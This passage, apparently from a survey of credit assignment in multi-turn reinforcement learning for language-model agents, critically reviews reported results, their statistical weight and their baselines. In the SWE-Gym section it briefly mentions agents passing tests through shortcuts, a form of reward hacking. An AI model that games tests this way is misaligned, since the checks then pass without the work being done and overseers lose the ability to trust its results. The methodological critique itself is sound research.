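| Sum | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Macro | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

On travel, reinforcement learning with any of these rewards at least roughly tripled the success rate, and the choice of reward changed the result by at most 5.8 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models need the staged Curriculum reward, that the 7B model does best with Sum, and that a sparse reward alone is suboptimal, because Success, the sparse reward, never came first. The ranking is weak evidence for these conclusions. Success came second at two of the three sizes and was never more than 3.3 points behind the best reward. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between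 two scores has a standard error of roughly 2 points, even before any variation between training runs.

On the unfamiliar questions, the 7B agent trained with Sum fell 5.2 points below its starting checkpoint. Wu and colleagues argue that overly dense rewards made the agent too specialized in travel planning. However, the agent trained with Success, the sparsest reward, also lost 3.2 points, and the one trained with Curriculum, which uses both, lost only 0.8. Nearly half of Sum's loss comes from Bamboogle, a dataset of only 125 questions. Macro ranked first or second at every model size, which makes it a reasonable choice, but the results don't consistently rise or fall with reward density.

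Other choices in the same study mattered more. A 3B agent trained only on hard requests succeeded 25.9 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for one trained on a mixture of difficulties. A method that branches where the model is uncertain raised the 1.5B agent's success rate from 30.1 to 37.5 per cent. With the 7B agent, it lowered the success rate from 62.8 to 58.3 per cent and used about 50 per cent more computing time.

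### Rewards at more turns

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded individual turns. They trained a 7B model on TextWorld, which generates text adventure games, and varied how often the game gave rewards. They used both PPO, which has a critic, and RLOO, which has no critic and compares each attempt with the average of the others.

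| Average turns per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

PPO with the intermediate density did no better than the model before training, which succeeded 29 per cent of the time. Wang and Ammanabrolu suggest that RLOO is less sensitive to reward density because its estimates are unbiased, and they warn that poorly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent. They don't establish why PPO did worse with some extra rewards and better with many. With 100 test games, the drop from 41 to 29 per cent is less than two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance. The gains from the densest reward are larger, but they too come from one reported result per setting.

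Their second test used SWE-Gym, a collection of real software tasks, and an 8B model trained with GRPO:

| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4% |
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |
| Fraction of the real tests passed | 22% |

How strongly this result supports partial credit depends on what the score measures. The paper's table labels it a success rate, but the description of the experiments defines SWE-Gym scores as the share of tests passed. With only 25 test tasks, a success rate from a single evaluation would have to be a multiple of 4 per cent, and neither 4.2 nor 22 is. If the score is the share of tests passed, the researchers trained the best agent on the same measure they used to judge it. That agent passed more tests, but it may not have fixed many more bugs, and agents can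 also pass tests through shortcuts like those Xiaomi found.

It is easier to explain why the all-or-nothing reward failed. With four attempts in each GRPO group, even a 4 per cent success rate would leave 85 per cent of groups with no success. All four attempts would then get the same reward, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Partial credit gives those failures different rewards. But it is still a single number given at the end, so the experiment provides little evidence about assigning credit to single turns.

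### The same total, paid earlier

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Architectures*, report the largest benefit from rewarding individual turns. In their system, M-ASK, copies of one 7B model play five roles: planning, searching, summarizing the results, updating a record of what is known, and answering. During training, the answering role writes a provisional answer after every search. The searching, summarizing and updating roles share, as their reward, the change in that answer's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer.

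Without discounting, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, as TRACE's basic credits do. So for those three roles, the denser reward changes when credit arrives but not which complete attempts score best.

Chen and colleagues then replaced all the turn-level rewards with the final score. On questions that need one document, the average F1 score fell by 3.91 points, from 58.6 to 54.7. On questions that need several, it fell by 15.23 points, from 43.7 to 28.5. This fits the expectation that shared credit does more harm when the chain of searches is longer.

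Without its turn-level rewards, M-ASK lost 15 points on multi-document questions and fell below Search-R1, a single agent trained on the final reward, which scored 35.6. Part of M-ASK's loss therefore probably comes from the difficulty of training five roles on one shared score. Removing the turn-level rewards also removed the separate scores for the planning and answering roles.

Chen and colleagues trained each full system ten times, which is unusual. By step 1,000, Search-R1 had collapsed in nine runs and M-ASK in none. M-ASK also divides up the work and writes much shorter responses, so its stability may not come from its rewards.

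### Recovering from mistakes

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent makes better decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after GRPO training on final rewards. They collected states from both versions' attempts, sampled 16 next actions from each version in every state, and compared the actions' average quality.

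Two tasks allowed a fairly precise measure of quality. This version of FrozenLake had no random slips, so Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, where the agent submits a program, reads the test results and revises it, they measured the share of tests each program passed.

The trained 4B model chose the better action in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake states and 46.8 per cent of DeepCoder-MT states. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average final reward rose by 0.331 while the average quality of individual actions fell by 0.097.

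The trained model did better after a mistake. To create mistakes, Zhu and colleagues made a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake and had a small model damage a program in DeepCoder-MT.

| After a mistake | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, finished successfully | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| DeepCoder-MT, finished successfully | 22.9% | 38.5% |
| BFCL (tool use), corrected a failed call | 27.2% | 41.4% |

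The trained model also chose the better next action in about two thirds of the error states on FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT.

A mistake that the agent can reliably undo has a true advantage close to zero, so perfect credit would have much the same result here as uniform credit, which rewards a bad edit whenever the agent recovers from it. The FrozenLake measure discounts by 0.95 per move, so it penalizes detours that the training reward ignored as long as the agent finished in time. The DeepCoder-MT measure has a different limitation, which is that a program that fails more tests can still reveal more about the problem.

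If training makes detours cheap, the agent should do worse when it has fewer turns. Zhu and colleagues gave each 4B model eight attempts per task and measured how often at least one succeeded:

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
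| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (databases) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

With a quarter of the turns, training brought no benefit on any task. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks become impossible with so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task with its first program.

With enough turns, the trained models stayed ahead even when the trained and untrained models each had up to 128 attempts per task. So training did more than make the untrained model's occasional successes more frequent. A possible explanation from Zhu and colleagues is that the untrained model could take any one step of a successful attempt but would rarely take them all in order. On Terminal-Bench, the untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions almost the same probability as its own. But small differences at each turn add up, and over a whole successful attempt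 by the trained model, the trained model's log-probability was about 228 higher than the untrained model's.

### Finer credit on the same tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewarding each FrozenLake move with its exact value. This improved performance with few turns, as did GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state. Few real tasks have exact step values, however. When GPT-5.6-Sol instead scored each action from 0 to 10, its scores didn't consistently improve performance.

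These are the results for GRPO, GiGPO and PPO with all turns available, again with eight attempts per task:

| Task and model | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 72.4 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 78.0 | 71.5 | 85.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 66.5 | 58.7 | 64.8 |
| BFCL, 4B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 33.4 |
| BFCL, 8B | 45.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 41.0 |
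| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 49.4 | 45.6 | 45.0 |

On BFCL, GRPO, GiGPO and PPO were within a few points of one another. GiGPO beat GRPO in only two of the eight rows, and PPO beat GRPO in four. On the programming and database tasks, the two finer methods did worse than GRPO with both models.

This isn't quite a fair test of either method. Zhu and colleagues let GiGPO compare two visits to a state only if the same number of turns remained, which makes matches rarer than in the original method. They also started PPO's critic without a warm-up, and the lack of one seriously hurt T1's first run. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts also differs from the usual success rate, and may barely rise when a method makes an agent more reliable on tasks it can already solve.

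*AdaStep* offers a reason why extra credit can do harm. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, point out that the return after a step also depends on later actions, the environment and the length of the attempt. Their method reduces the weight on step-level credit where such noise dominates. In the simplest case, where the errors average zero and are unrelated to the true advantages, the weight that minimizes the squared error is

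w = variance of the true advantages / (variance of the true advantages + variance of the noise)

If the true advantages at some state have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, then w is 0.0025 / 0.065, or about 0.04, so the trainer should almost ignore the local estimate. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements with three models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld.

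On Zhu and colleagues' tasks, varying the turn limit during training helped more than assigning credit more finely. Their method, BudgetMix, gives each group of attempts a random limit between 10 and 100 per cent of the full number of turns. With the 4B model, it raised GRPO's average over all tasks and limits from 39.5 to 44.3. Switching from GRPO to GiGPO raised the average only to 40.9, and switching to PPO only to 40.3. BudgetMix had an advantage in this test because its agents had practised with short limits. Still, early mistakes are more likely to make an attempt fail when the limit is short, so even a plain outcome reward then discourages them.

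### What large training runs disclose

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion parameters, provides the most detailed evidence from a very large model. Its main training formula uses one advantage for each whole attempt, though a mask can exclude some tokens, and Xiaomi adds adjustments for faulty tool calls. Much of the added detail comes from a grader that compares attempts at the same task, so two solutions that pass the same tests can receive different credit. Grading took 12.7 per cent of the cost of reinforcement learning, which came to $2.6 million. The model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training.

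In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models to use a terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. They rewarded only outcomes and used a variant of GRPO. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a 9B model improved from 20.5 to 29.6 per cent. When they changed only the set of training tasks, scores ranged from 15.9 to 29.6 per cent, and their own tasks produced the highest score. That range is wider than most of the gains reported for new credit assignment methods.

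T1 used a critic instead. The three reports show that agents can improve through long attempts with one main score per attempt, but three are too few to show what is usual. MiMo's attempts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, and uniform credit should be very noisy at that length.

Large batches are one likely reason Xiaomi's training worked. Xiaomi used about 25,000 attempts per update, while Ivison and colleagues used 256. Other things being equal, a batch about 100 times larger gives a gradient estimate with a tenth of the noise. A company that can afford such batches therefore has less to gain from better credit assignment than a laboratory limited to smaller ones.

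### How much the comparisons can bear

Zhang audited what 42 papers on credit assignment reported. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents gave evidence from repeated training runs. The papers weren't a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Without repeated runs, small gains are hard to interpret. If a method's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, two runs of that method will differ by more than 3 points almost half the time. Many gains in this field are about that size.

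Combining the papers' results doesn't solve the problem, because the papers use different models, data, tasks and numbers of attempts. Zhang removed an earlier list of reported gains from the survey for this reason. Few papers on agents share a benchmark, and those that do mostly use ALFWorld and WebShop, where newer methods already score so high that there is little room for improvement.

Larger models are another gap in the evidence. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), which proposes a credit method for agents, mainly tested models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues also stopped at 7 billion, and by that size extra branching had gone from helping to hurting. According to Zhang, researchers have also tested current methods on attempts of just 5 to 30 turns, far fewer than real software agents routinely take.

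Zhang finds no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for finer credit or for more attempts. The closest evidence comes from the tests of PROVER and TWICE, in which GRPO gained little from extra attempts and both branching methods did better. Each test covers only one or two compute budgets, on fairly short tasks.

Most of the favourable results come from researchers testing their own methods, including TRACE's lead of about six points over GRPO. Feng and colleagues, who designed GiGPO, reported gains over GRPO of 7 to 14 points on ALFWorld and WebShop. Zhu and colleagues, who had no stake in GiGPO's success and used it only as a baseline, found that it did worse than GRPO in six of eight comparisons. The tasks and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other.
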